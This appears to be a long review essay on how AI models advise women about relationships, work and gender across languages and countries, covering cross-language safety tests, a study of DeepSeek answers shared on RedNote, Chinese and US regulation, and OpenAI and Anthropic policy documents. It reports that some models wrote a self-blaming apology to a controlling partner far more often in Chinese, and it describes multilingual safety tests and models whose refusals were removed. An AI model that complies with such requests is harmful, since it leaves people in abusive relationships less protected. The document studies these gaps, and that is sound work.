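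The survey comparison by Haslett and colleagues suggests the same thing, since asking in Chinese barely moved the models' answers towards those of Chinese respondents. Norms that barely change a model's answer about divorce seem unlikely to cut its refusals from 84% to 2%, though answering a survey question and writing a letter are very different tasks.

Yet Chinese developers do plenty of safety work in Chinese. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test requests based on a Chinese safety standard and put them to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, in Chinese and English. Overall, both models gave harmful answers more often in English, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. R1 averaged about 62% in English and 22% in Chinese, while V3's gap was under four points.

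Qwen, too, can refuse in many languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave Qwen3.5-27B harmful requests in 60 languages, and on average it complied with fewer than 1 in 200. That average is too low for its refusal rate to have collapsed in any one of the languages.

The safety-training explanation therefore has to be narrower. These tests use requests that are openly dangerous or that Chinese rules forbid. The risks that Ying and colleagues report on include separatism, trade secrets and gender discrimination, but none is specifically about abuse by a partner. A letter of apology looks like an ordinary writing task, and the reason to decline it is clear only from the relationship. American companies may have trained their models on cases like this, mostly in English, while Chinese companies concentrated on other subjects. That would also help explain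 why Mistral's, Meta's and Google's models did badly in Chinese, since few developers anywhere would have covered abusive relationships in that language.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Extra training in Chinese on how to respond to controlling partners might lead Qwen to decline the letter, but it wouldn't show why Qwen hadn't declined before. Enough training could change the response whether the cause was a norm from Chinese text or a gap in its earlier training.

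Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used a more informative design. They took versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, then trained copies to refuse again using examples in different languages. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, initially complied with 68% of harmful requests across 12 European languages. After training only in English, it complied with almost none in English but 20% in Slovenian. When it was trained in all 12 languages instead, the Slovenian figure was 1.5%.

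Their 12-language training set was twelve times the size of the English one, so some of the benefit may have come from the number of examples. A new experiment should avoid this flaw. In the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, training only in English worked slightly better on average.

To test the home-language effect, a researcher could take a Qwen base model and train two copies on cases of coercive control. One copy would get most of its examples in English. The other would get the same number of examples, matched in content but split equally between English and Chinese. The training would need to be light enough that neither copy declined every time, because heavy training could hide a difference between the languages.

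If the evenly trained copy declined the letter equally often in both languages, unequal safety training would be the better explanation. If it still wrote the letter more often in Chinese, the cause would be something the model had learned earlier, which could include norms about couples. A second letter, in which an employee accepts the blame for her manager's tracking of her private phone, would help narrow down the cause. A model that wrote both letters in Chinese would be showing a general tendency to help people submit, while one that wrote only the letter to the partner would be applying a norm about couples.

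### The case for equal protection

Chang and colleagues argue that a woman should get the same protection whatever language she writes in. If she writes in Chinese, she may live in Taiwan, Singapore or Canada. And if she does live somewhere that tolerates a partner's control, a model that protects her less for that reason fails the person with the fewest other sources of help. They add that language can be a proxy for national origin, which European discrimination law protects. But they doubt that the EU's AI Act would class a consumer assistant as high-risk, so their argument is mainly moral.

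They also note that when they collected the data in June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were free only within tight limits, while DeepSeek and Qwen allowed much more free use. A woman who needs to come back many times and can't pay may therefore end up with a model that protects her less.

The request named no country, so the test can't show whether saying where the woman lives would change the answer, as it often did in Jeripity Venkata's audit. For example, it doesn't show whether a woman who wrote in Chinese and said she lived in Toronto would get a refusal. Chang and colleagues want a test that combines languages with stated countries. They also left out national models such as India's, which some Hindi speakers will use.

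The main objection is that this kind of equal protection applies an English-language standard to everyone. Chang and colleagues scored the answers against what an advocate for victims of coercive control would say, and they accept that this approach is broadly Western. They reply that when a model names the control, counters the self-blame and affirms the woman's right to decide, she is still free to reject its reading and stay with her partner. They think any real choice requires these things, whatever tradition she belongs to, and the same argument supports a rights floor more generally. They add that a Western bias in the scoring can't explain why a French model gave way in French. They concede that something may be lost if every language is held to the standard of English.

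This reply does better in telling the woman that she is being controlled, which adds to what she knows, than in declining to write the letter, which she may have had a reason to request. In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, British women describe going along with a partner's demands, or seeming to, to stay safe. One kept silent because she knew it calmed his anger, while she planned how to leave. In Data & Society's *How AI Systems Can Misread Domestic Violence*, Hawra Rabaan describes a Muslim woman who quietly saved money for years. Rabaan calls such patience "agency under constraint" and warns that AI systems may mistake it for passivity.

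Giving in does not reliably protect women, though. *A Scoping Review on the Coping Strategies Used by Intimate Partner Violence Survivors* summarises a study of 107 women in Bosnian shelters, in which doing whatever the partner wanted usually made matters worse. Because the study covered only women in shelters, it may have missed those for whom compliance worked. A letter is also riskier than silence, because her partner can keep it and use it against her.

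The safest answer probably depends on what her partner will do if he gets no letter. A model could ask her that, give her a helpline number, and offer to draft a short message that calms him without accepting blame. Chang and colleagues scored only the first reply to a scripted request, so they could not see whether a model that declined would have gone on to offer this help.

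## Chinese women ask DeepSeek about sexism and share the answers

On RedNote, a Chinese social media platform also known as Xiaohongshu, women post their questions to DeepSeek along with its answers, and other users comment. These posts show how real users react to the advice, which Chang and colleagues couldn't study because the woman who asked for their letter was fictional. Runhua Zhang, Ziqi Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 430 of the posts in *When LLMs Enter Everyday Feminism on Chinese Social Media*. Users mostly welcomed the advice, but the researchers judged that it usually encouraged women to improve themselves within existing norms and seldom to challenge them.

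RedNote has around 100 million monthly users, about 70% of them women. Many of the posts carry the hashtag "women's growth", which had 43.1 billion views by September 2025. The phrase suggests self-improvement, but women also use it to discuss marriage, family pressure and unfair treatment at work. Zhang and colleagues call this everyday feminism, meaning small personal acts, such as objecting to a sexist remark, rather than organised campaigns.

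### How the researchers chose the posts

In May 2025 the researchers searched RedNote for "women's growth" and "DeepSeek" together, using ten new accounts because the platform shows different results to different accounts. They found 2,245 posts, or 819 without duplicates. They then dropped 389, including advertisements, lists of prompts and questions that weren't specific to women. The remaining 430 were posted between January, when DeepSeek released its chatbot, and May. Newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote the answers.

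In 313 of the posts, users wanted advice on developing themselves. In another 98, they tried to make sense of something, such as why most swear words have women in them, and in 19 they looked for comfort. The researchers closely read 139 posts from the first group whose questions were very broad, such as how a woman can live without regrets, and so left the definition of a good life for a woman up to DeepSeek.

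### What feminist critical discourse analysis does

Critical discourse analysis is the study of how the wording of a text makes some arrangements of power look normal, and the feminist version concentrates on power between women and men. For example, advice that a woman should plan her career around childbirth assumes that she will have children and that the planning is her job, even if nothing in the advice is false or insulting.

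Zhang and colleagues based their analysis on the work of Naila Kabeer, who defines empowerment as gaining the ability to make important life choices after being denied it. Kabeer divides empowerment into resources, agency (the ability to set goals and act on them) and achievements. Two researchers read the answers in Chinese, marked every achievement that DeepSeek presented as desirable, and recorded whether it adapted to existing gender arrangements or challenged them. Then they noted which resources the answer mentioned, such as skills, money or legal help, and what kind of action it recommended. They developed their categories on batches of 20 posts, settled disagreements in weekly meetings, and finally looked for recurring combinations of resources, action and goal.

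One answer, for instance, told women to list their skills and professional certificates in a spreadsheet, plan each year's improvements, and aim to become a project manager within three years with a 70% higher salary. The skills and certificates are the resources, planning is the agency, and promotion is the achievement. The researchers classified the goal as adapting because the answer presents promotion as a result of effort and leaves out discrimination.

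They found 842 goals in the 139 answers, which followed three patterns.

| Pattern | Goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving oneself within existing structures | 666 (79.1%) | Earn extra money at weekends through bookkeeping or tutoring |
| Resisting with a plan | 74 (8.8%) | Find allies at work, and answer bias with data, company procedures or the law |
| Challenging norms directly | 102 (12.1%) | Ignore deadlines such as marrying before 30, and feel free to start again |

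Of the 109 goals about marriage and family, 95 involved adapting to existing structures, and the answers often assumed that women would marry. One answer advised women without a reliable partner by 35 to start freezing their eggs or planning for single motherhood, but didn't mention the cost.

The 79% figure depends partly on wording. The researchers counted becoming "economically capable" as adapting, but economic autonomy "as the key to life choices" as challenging, although a second job could serve either goal. They also counted a prenuptial agreement as adapting, though one could make leaving easier for a wife. The article doesn't report how often the two readers agreed before they discussed a case, and another team might well classify some cases differently.

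The questions also invited this kind of advice, since someone who asks how ordinary girls can quickly improve themselves will probably get a list of things to do. The close reading left out the 98 posts in which users asked about subjects such as beauty standards and feminist ideas, and DeepSeek may have said more about the causes of inequality in those.

### What other users thought

The 139 posts had 3,211 relevant comments. Of these, 49.2% approved of the advice, 16.0% rejected it, and 7.6% took it seriously but adjusted or questioned it. The other 27.2% took no position, mostly because the commenter was just tagging another user. About two-thirds of the comments that took a position were favourable. More than half of the favourable ones were short reactions like "Awesome", without a reason. The most common reason given was that the answer had moved or comforted the commenter.

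Some exchanges were more critical. When DeepSeek recommended cultivating influential contacts, one user asked whether hard work would really get her an acquaintance in every department of a top hospital. Under advice on improving one's mind, another asked how people with only a primary education were supposed to "read more books". In all, 190 comments pointed out that the advice required money, time, education or connections that many women lack, almost as many as the 197 that praised it as practical.

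So some users made the same criticism as the researchers. Users and researchers may also have liked some of the same advice. About half of the favourable comments concerned goals in which a woman redefines who she is, though these made up only about a ninth of all goals. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a comment that just says "Awesome" can only be linked to a goal through the post it appears under. But nearly three-quarters of the rejections were of advice to subvert norms, and commenters warned that some of it was dangerous or illegal.

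The women and men who posted the answers were even more positive than the commenters. Only six of the 430 posts criticised DeepSeek. Four objected to its career advice, such as its assumption that women should balance work and family. The other two complained that DeepSeek told a woman in a toxic relationship to give her partner space, but told men in similar situations to document evidence and contact the authorities. Two complaints are weak evidence, but they are consistent with how readily DeepSeek wrote the letter to a controlling partner when asked in Chinese.

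### Why women post a model's words

For a second study, *Without AI, I Would Never Share This Online*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 women who had posted conversations with a model alongside their own experiences. The women had used DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Many had discussed such experiences publicly only or mainly in these posts.

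The women used the models partly to put those experiences into words. Some typed in fragments while still upset and got back an orderly account they felt others could follow. They also thought a post should be useful to other women, and a private story seemed more worth sharing once the model had connected it to psychology or society.

Before posting, many women worried they were being too sensitive. DeepSeek told one woman that her burnout was a warning sign and did not mean she was fragile, which encouraged her to write about it. Others expected readers to doubt or attack them. One woman wrote about a sexual assault by a classmate and included screenshots in which Doubao called it sexual assault, hoping they would lead readers to take her side. Another felt safer posting a model's words because few critics could claim to know more than an AI.

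Their fear of attack was realistic. In *Persuasion or Insulting?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found uncivil language in 55.5% of the posts they studied from Chinese online debates about women's everyday needs, such as more public toilets.

The models gave these women more than self-improvement plans. Doubao told one woman that the man who committed the assault was to blame for it. The model's authority helped her, but it would also make bad advice harder to dismiss, including advice to give a toxic partner space. The researchers also worry that the models' calm, reasonable tone could make angry accounts seem less acceptable. They interviewed only women who had gone on to post, relied on the women's memories, and did not compare the Chinese models with ChatGPT.

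### Is self-improvement advice particularly Chinese?

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the closest comparison with American models. Van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum to DeepSeek, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and the French Ministral 8B. He compared each answer with the most popular suitable comment by a person. To measure whether the advice leaned toward leaving or staying, he counted words about leaving, such as "divorce", and words about staying, such as "communicate".

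Words about leaving made up 58% of this vocabulary in the human comments, 40% in DeepSeek's answers, 37% in Gemini's and 22% in GPT-4.1-nano's. GPT-4.1-nano also used therapy terms, such as "self-worth", more than four times as often as people did. When a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store, GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries, while the top comment told her to plan her exit. Van Nuenen argues that the models encourage people to manage their feelings when they may need to change their situation.

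So an American model can also treat a woman's problem as something for her to work on, and in this test DeepSeek did so less than GPT-4.1-nano. The comparison is loose because the posts were in English, some of their writers were men, and the models were small or old. Forum users also favour leaving more than most people do, and advice to manage one's feelings about a husband differs from advice to collect certificates.

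Zhang and colleagues mention a study closer to their subject, in which Melada Sudajit-apa had ChatGPT write 40 stories about life-changing experiences. The women in the stories were powerful and independent, but the stories rarely explained how these women had succeeded. Chatbot advice has been warmly received outside China too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's advice above that of human columnists but still preferred to take their own problems to a person.

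RedNote is another likely influence. It was already full of routines for becoming a successful woman, and the women in the interviews felt that a post should offer something practical. Users who want an audience there therefore have a reason to ask DeepSeek for a plan and to share only answers that contain one. DeepSeek may give quite different answers in conversations that nobody posts.

The advice often includes details specific to China, such as the junior accountant exam, but the tendency to turn a problem into a personal to-do list probably comes more from the questions, the platform and the general style of chatbots. A researcher could test this by asking DeepSeek and ChatGPT the 139 questions in both languages, then asking them again with "men" in place of "women". If men got the same lists, the advice would reflect a general belief in self-improvement rather than a norm about women,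 though it would still overlook barriers that mainly women face.

### Limits on feminist discussion in China

Chinese platforms restrict feminist writing more than attacks on it, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Kwak Jae-hun's Korean article *Washington Post: Chinese Government Fans "Anti-Feminism"* (2026). Weibo, a large microblogging site, removed the account Feminist Voices in 2018. In 2021 it suspended an activist who had protested about the shortage of women's toilets in Beijing, accusing her of stirring up gender conflict. An account that blames feminism for destroying the birth rate and the nation is still online, with 500,000 followers. But the restrictions are uneven. In China Digital Times' *Translation* (2026), a feminist blogger reports that the official Women's Federation pressured her through her father, and her post about it stayed up.

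After such removals, the Chinese web contains less open feminist argument and relatively more self-improvement content and hostility to feminism. Training on it could make a model's advice milder, but nobody outside DeepSeek has been able to check its training data. Some feminist theory clearly reached the model, because one answer recommended the Japanese feminist Chizuko Ueno and the American feminist bell hooks.

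Filters can also act after the model has answered. In a small, informal test in November 2026, AIthropology Lab's *Las respuestas que desaparecen* (2026) asked nine models about feminism in China, and twice an answer appeared on the screen and then vanished. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek described a question about the deletion of feminist accounts as sensitive.

The same limits affect what women want from a model. If a public complaint can bring insults or a suspended account, women can more safely use a private conversation to work out whether something was unfair, and a post about personal growth to raise it afterwards.

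They may also have affected which posts the researchers could find. In 2023, *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, by Zhou and Sanfilippo, recorded complaints on Weibo about Baidu's Ernie, which had told a user that women should marry between 20 and 25 because they lose value afterwards. ChatGPT had called the timing a personal choice. The complaints recorded in April were no longer visible in August, which Zhou and Sanfilippo attributed to censorship. If RedNote lost posts in the same way, the 430 surviving posts would make women look more satisfied with DeepSeek than they were.

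### When users and researchers disagree

A woman who reads one answer can tell whether it comforts her and whether she could follow it, but she can't see that most of the other answers also leave out discrimination. The researchers could see this pattern because they read the answers together, but they did not find out whether any woman who followed the advice was better off a year later. They also note that they are highly educated and have lived mainly in large Chinese cities, so their reading may not represent rural women's views.

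The researchers' standard may also be too demanding for some users. Adapting may be a woman's best choice when she could lose her account or her job for open defiance, and the researchers accept that small steps are often more realistic in China than confrontation. But DeepSeek could have described the obstacles without telling anyone to confront them. One commenter did this by warning that passing the accounting exam was not much use, because employers would not even interview an unmarried, childless woman.

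## What governments and developers have written about a model's values

DeepSeek's maker has to follow Chinese government rules about what its chatbot may write, and companies that sell models to American federal agencies must now follow a separate set of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents on how they want their models to behave. Little of this writing is about wives, husbands or housework. It can still affect the advice a model gives a woman whose husband wants her to leave her job, because it limits what a developer may train into the model and what a local version may change.

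### Core socialist values and sex discrimination in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values". It also requires them to prevent discrimination, including sex discrimination, when they choose training data, build and improve a model, and run the service.

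The twelve official core socialist values include freedom, equality and harmony. A model could cite equality to tell the wife to keep her job, or harmony to tell her to give way, so the duty to uphold these values doesn't settle what it should advise.

Since November 2025 companies have also had a national standard for testing their models. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values. These are mostly about politics and public order, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and none mentions the family. One includes undermining social stability, which officials could perhaps apply to feminist arguments, given that Weibo suspended an activist for supposedly stirring up gender conflict. The standard lists gender discrimination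 separately but doesn't define it.

To test a model, a company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover every risk and every language the service supports. At least 50 must be about gender discrimination. The company then samples the model's answers, and at least 90% of them must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to all the sampled answers together, so a model could fail all 50 questions on gender discrimination, pass the other 1,950, and still score 97.5%.

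Some answers would clearly fail, such as Ernie's 2023 statement that women lose value after 25. But telling someone to marry young because most families hope for it might pass, and so might telling a wife to find an arrangement that suits her husband. Without a definition, much depends on who marks the answers.

The standard also limits refusals. A model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and it should answer all others. Each company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should not refuse, at least 20 of them on gender.

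This might be another reason DeepSeek and Qwen so often wrote the letter to the controlling partner in Chinese, since a request for help with an apology isn't obviously extreme. But the explanation is weak, because the same limits apply in every language the service supports, and both models usually declined in English. The standard also counts endangering another person's mental health as a risk, and a letter that accepts constant tracking might do that.

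One provision requires companies to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which could pull a model towards majority opinion. If a mother asks whether her children will suffer because she works, research and public opinion may support different answers. Most Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey agreed that children suffer when their mother works. The provision is about accuracy, so it matters more for a factual question like hers than for advice on what to do. It does not specify whose perception counts as mainstream.

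The letters GB/T in the standard's number mean it is recommended, not mandatory. But it is meant to support the filing process for chatbots that can influence public opinion, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, says it is unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

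### The American order on "woke AI"

In the United States, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that President Trump signed in July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market, so the order doesn't apply to the version of ChatGPT or Claude that a wife uses at home. It could affect that version indirectly if a company decided that making one version for everyone was cheaper than making two.

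Agencies may buy only models whose developers follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

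The order refers to gender mostly in its description of DEI, which includes distorting or suppressing facts about sex, manipulating how the sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by sex. The description also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and "transgenderism", a term the order doesn't define. Trump's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and another that put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse.

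None of this settles what a model should advise the wife. Encouraging her either to keep her job or to give it up could count as an ideological judgement about women's roles, but the concepts Trump named belong to only one side of that argument. Other answers are more clearly at risk. For example, if a woman asks an agency's chatbot why her manager keeps promoting men, it might no longer mention unconscious bias.

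Kazemi and colleagues added to their story prompts an instruction to balance the genders. Under the order, a vendor that hid such an instruction in the system prompt of a federal product would risk breaking the neutrality principle, but an employee could type it herself without that risk because the order allows judgements that the user prompts.

Trump directed that vendors be allowed to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specification or similar document that shows their ideological judgements. A developer that publishes its principles could argue that it already complies, even if those principles favour a wife's autonomy.

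The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order and until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI" and doesn't mention gender. Agencies must request the developer's acceptable-use policy, a technical summary such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

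An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, filters and bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules, which would reveal any change made for China or the UAE that ended up in the model on sale. The guidance gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. A vendor could similarly test advice by giving a model the same marital problem from a wife and from a husband, but nothing requires it to. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

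The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause, and the part on ideology kept changing. The March draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). That draft required vendors to make only "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier and would have required vendors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

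The GSA's final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

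The word "unsolicited" matters for advice because users sometimes ask for a judgement, as when a woman asks whether she should go back to work after having a baby. If she asks only how many weeks of leave she can take, and the model adds that mothers belong at home or that fathers should do their share, the judgement is unsolicited.

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a day later, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told its buyers that compliance with Trump's order was mandatory and gave them contract wording to adapt. The order still stands, but what a vendor has to promise depends on which agency is buying. The budget office's guidance runs until December 2027 unless the office's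 director extends it.

### A ChatGPT for the UAE's government

These purchasing rules don't stop an American company from building a model with a political line for another government. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the president's brother, on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The new version was to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

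OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with restrictions where Emirati law required them. Gender came up only in a hypothetical case in which a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request broke local law.

Albergotti doesn't mention marriage or women's work, but a government version could still give different advice on both. OpenAI adapts a model to a country through post-training, and Bhatia and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's stance on contested topics. If the training examples for an Emirati version came from official speeches and ministry websites, the model could pick up the government's view of the family along with its politics, even if nobody intended it.

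OpenAI's work with Abu Dhabi has since grown. The partnership with the emirate's government began early in 2026, according to an official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). On 2 November, OpenAI signed four agreements there, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one, G42's subsidiary Inception42 agreed to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE.

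Another agreement covers a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. The government puts its regulations into a form that a model can read. The model then compares each application with them and shows which rule it relied on, and an official makes the decision. The first pilot covers food imports. It is unclear whether officials also use the specially tuned ChatGPT that Albergotti described, or whether OpenAI agreed to the political line.

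The two projects would carry a country's norms in different ways. If the government extended the permit system to family matters, the system would apply whatever Emirati law provides about husbands and wives. Anyone reading an assessment could then look up the rule, which they couldn't do with a fine-tuned chatbot that leaned towards husbands.

The UAE also builds its own models, and Albergotti writes that it has long wanted them to reflect the country's culture and values as well as handle Arabic. The newest is Jais 3, from Inception42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Arafa (2026) reports in *Talking your language* that the Jais platform can transcribe formal Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries. Covering those dialects doesn't determine how a model answers when asked whether a wife should work, and people in the 19 countries don't agree on that question.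 Training India's Sarvam-M on Indian languages, for example, hardly changed its lean towards American opinion.

### What OpenAI allows a local version to change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which appeared on the same day as Albergotti's article, sets out the company's policy on localisation. OpenAI wants local versions to respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", and it was already piloting one for students in Estonia. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, it promises that localisation may affect language or tone but won't change the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI says it will state in the answer what type of information is missing and why if the law requires it to leave something out. It also promises to identify anything added and to keep safety-critical information easy for users to access.

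What a wife should do about her job is mostly not a factual question. Suppose a global and a local version of ChatGPT both correctly tell her how many married women in her country have jobs and what her legal rights are. The global version then advises her to tell her husband that she is staying at work, while the local one advises her to ask his mother to help them find a compromise. Both answers give the same facts and leave nothing out, so the local version's answer is consistent with OpenAI's promises about facts and disclosure.

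The promise about facts rules out some kinds of persuasion. A local version could not cite only the studies in which the children of working mothers did worse, because that would change the balance of the evidence. It also could not leave out that her husband has no legal power to make her resign, if that is the law where she lives. It could still treat his wishes as a good reason to resign.

Disclosure works best for filters. If a filter removes part of an answer about gay rights, OpenAI can tell the user that something is missing. Post-training that makes a model slightly more deferential to husbands would change many answers a little, but no answer would have a missing part to disclose. Most users wouldn't notice the change, because they would have to compare two versions and they see only one.

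The policy is also less clear about models that governments use internally. OpenAI's promises about facts and disclosure cover products it offers directly to consumers, and a chatbot for Emirati officials may not be one. But OpenAI says elsewhere that the rules in its Model Spec apply wherever its models are deployed, so it may intend the promises to apply more widely.

OpenAI's "red lines" apply to every deployment, including work for governments. They rule out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and uses that undermine human autonomy. OpenAI seems to have graver abuses in mind than a model talking a wife out of her job, though she might reasonably think this had undermined her autonomy. Suggesting that she look for a compromise would probably not cross a red line.

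### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and the company trains them to follow it. The promise about facts comes from its principle of an objective point of view. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI also applied this principle to cultural differences. When a user's local context is clear, the model should describe the range of opinion there. It should adopt the local view on uncontroversial subjects and take no side on locally controversial ones, without deferring to censorship.

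For gender roles, the answer then depends on what counts as controversial and among whom. When Pew asked in 2010 whether men should get priority when jobs are scarce, Egyptian men were close to a consensus, and a model that went by their answers might adopt their view. Egyptian women were divided, so a model that went by their answers would stay neutral. Neither approach would lead the model to support the wife outright, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly did in Jeripity Venkata's audit.

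The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution focuses more on the person asking. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. On contested political and social questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion.

Both instructions apply to the wife's request. It calls for balance because people in many countries disagree about whether married women should work, and it calls for respecting her choice because she is making a decision about her own life. In the audit, the answers from Claude and the other models fit the view that the decision was hers. Someone who thinks spouses should make such decisions together would object that the constitution is not neutral, because it already treats the decision about her job as hers to make.

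Companies that build products on Claude can adjust its behaviour, but the constitution doesn't let them turn it against the basic interests of their users. A marriage-advice app could probably give Claude a more traditional tone. It's harder to tell whether the app could have Claude advise every wife to put her husband's career first, because people disagree about whether that harms her.

The two companies' documents differ more than their models' advice did. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude promoted autonomy about equally strongly. Either the documents lead to the same advice in practice, or something the companies share, such as similar training data or raters, affects the advice more than the documents' wording does.

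### Whether the rules change answers

Chinese companies and American government vendors must follow government rules, while OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own documents whenever they like. But a binding rule does not necessarily change what a company's model writes about gender. The Chinese measures had been in force for about two years when Haslett and colleagues published their finding that Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The models may well have complied, since neither the measures nor the standard requires a company to match public opinion on divorce or casual sex.

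The effects of the Chinese rules are easier to see on political subjects. In AIthropology Lab's small test, some answers about feminism in China vanished, which fits a standard whose first category is mostly about the state. A woman who asks DeepSeek about her marriage is less likely to have the answer filtered than one who asks why a feminist group lost its account.

The experiment by Kazemi and colleagues gives better evidence that written instructions can change a model's output. Asking for gender balance changed GPT-5.1's stories a great deal, but asking the models to match a country's real demographics brought no model's stories noticeably closer to local opinion. So if a vendor deleted a balancing instruction to satisfy an American agency, its model's stories would probably contain fewer women. If the agency asked for accurate portrayals instead, the stories might hardly change.

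Researchers could test the rules more directly by comparing two versions of one model. If a company supplies American agencies with a separate version, researchers could ask it and the public version the same questions about marriage, promotion and parental leave. They could also compare the global ChatGPT with any version for the UAE's government, asking both the same questions in Emirati Arabic. The questions should cover both a wife who wants to stop working and one who wants to continue.

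The effect of China's rules is harder to test because every public chatbot there has to follow them. Researchers could compare DeepSeek's app with a copy of the same open-weight model running on their own computers. Any difference would probably come from filters or hidden instructions in the app. This comparison would miss the effect of the rules on training, because it would be the same in both.

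## Who speaks for a community on gender

Neither OpenAI's localisation policy nor China's testing standard specifies whose norms or opinions count. Before a model can follow a wife's community on whether she should leave her job, someone has to decide which community is hers and who can describe its norms. Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1990s, mostly over how far a liberal state should let minority groups live by their own rules on marriage and the family. A company that offers one model in many countries faces much the same choice, although its model can only advise people, not punish them as a state can.

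### The case for following local norms

One reason to follow local norms is that outsiders often have no right to replace them. Kymlicka (1998) points out in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that a government can seriously harm a minority without violating any individual's rights. For example, it can encourage settlers to move into the minority's homeland until they outnumber the people already there. The right to move freely within a country even helps the settlers, and ethnic Russians cited it to defend settling in the Baltic republics. So when members of a group reject human-rights standards, they may be objecting to the people who impose them rather than to individual freedom.

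By the same reasoning, a Kenyan who dislikes an American chatbot's advice on marriage may object only that a company in California chose what millions of Kenyans would hear about their marriages without giving anyone in Kenya a say. But Kymlicka limits the argument to unjust relations between groups. Where those relations are more or less fair, he thinks it is right to demand respect for human rights, because ignoring those rights leaves weak people at the mercy of powerful people in their own community.

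Bhikhu Parekh, a British political theorist, puts more weight on what a way of life gives people. In *Varied Moral World*, he writes that a culture offers guidance on how to live, a sense of being rooted, and a community to turn to. A wife who defies her husband and both families with a model's encouragement may lose much of this, while the model loses nothing. Parekh also warns that constant outside criticism can make a community unite in its own defense and resist changes it might otherwise have made.

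Chandran Kukathas argues for the least interference in groups. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) argues that because people disagree about ethics, the state should tolerate groups whose practices most people dislike, as long as members are free to leave. He accepts that men often dominate such groups and that families bully daughters into marriages. But he expects that a central power strong enough to correct this would serve its own interests or do new damage. His example is Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and had them raised in white foster homes, mostly because they believed this would help the children.

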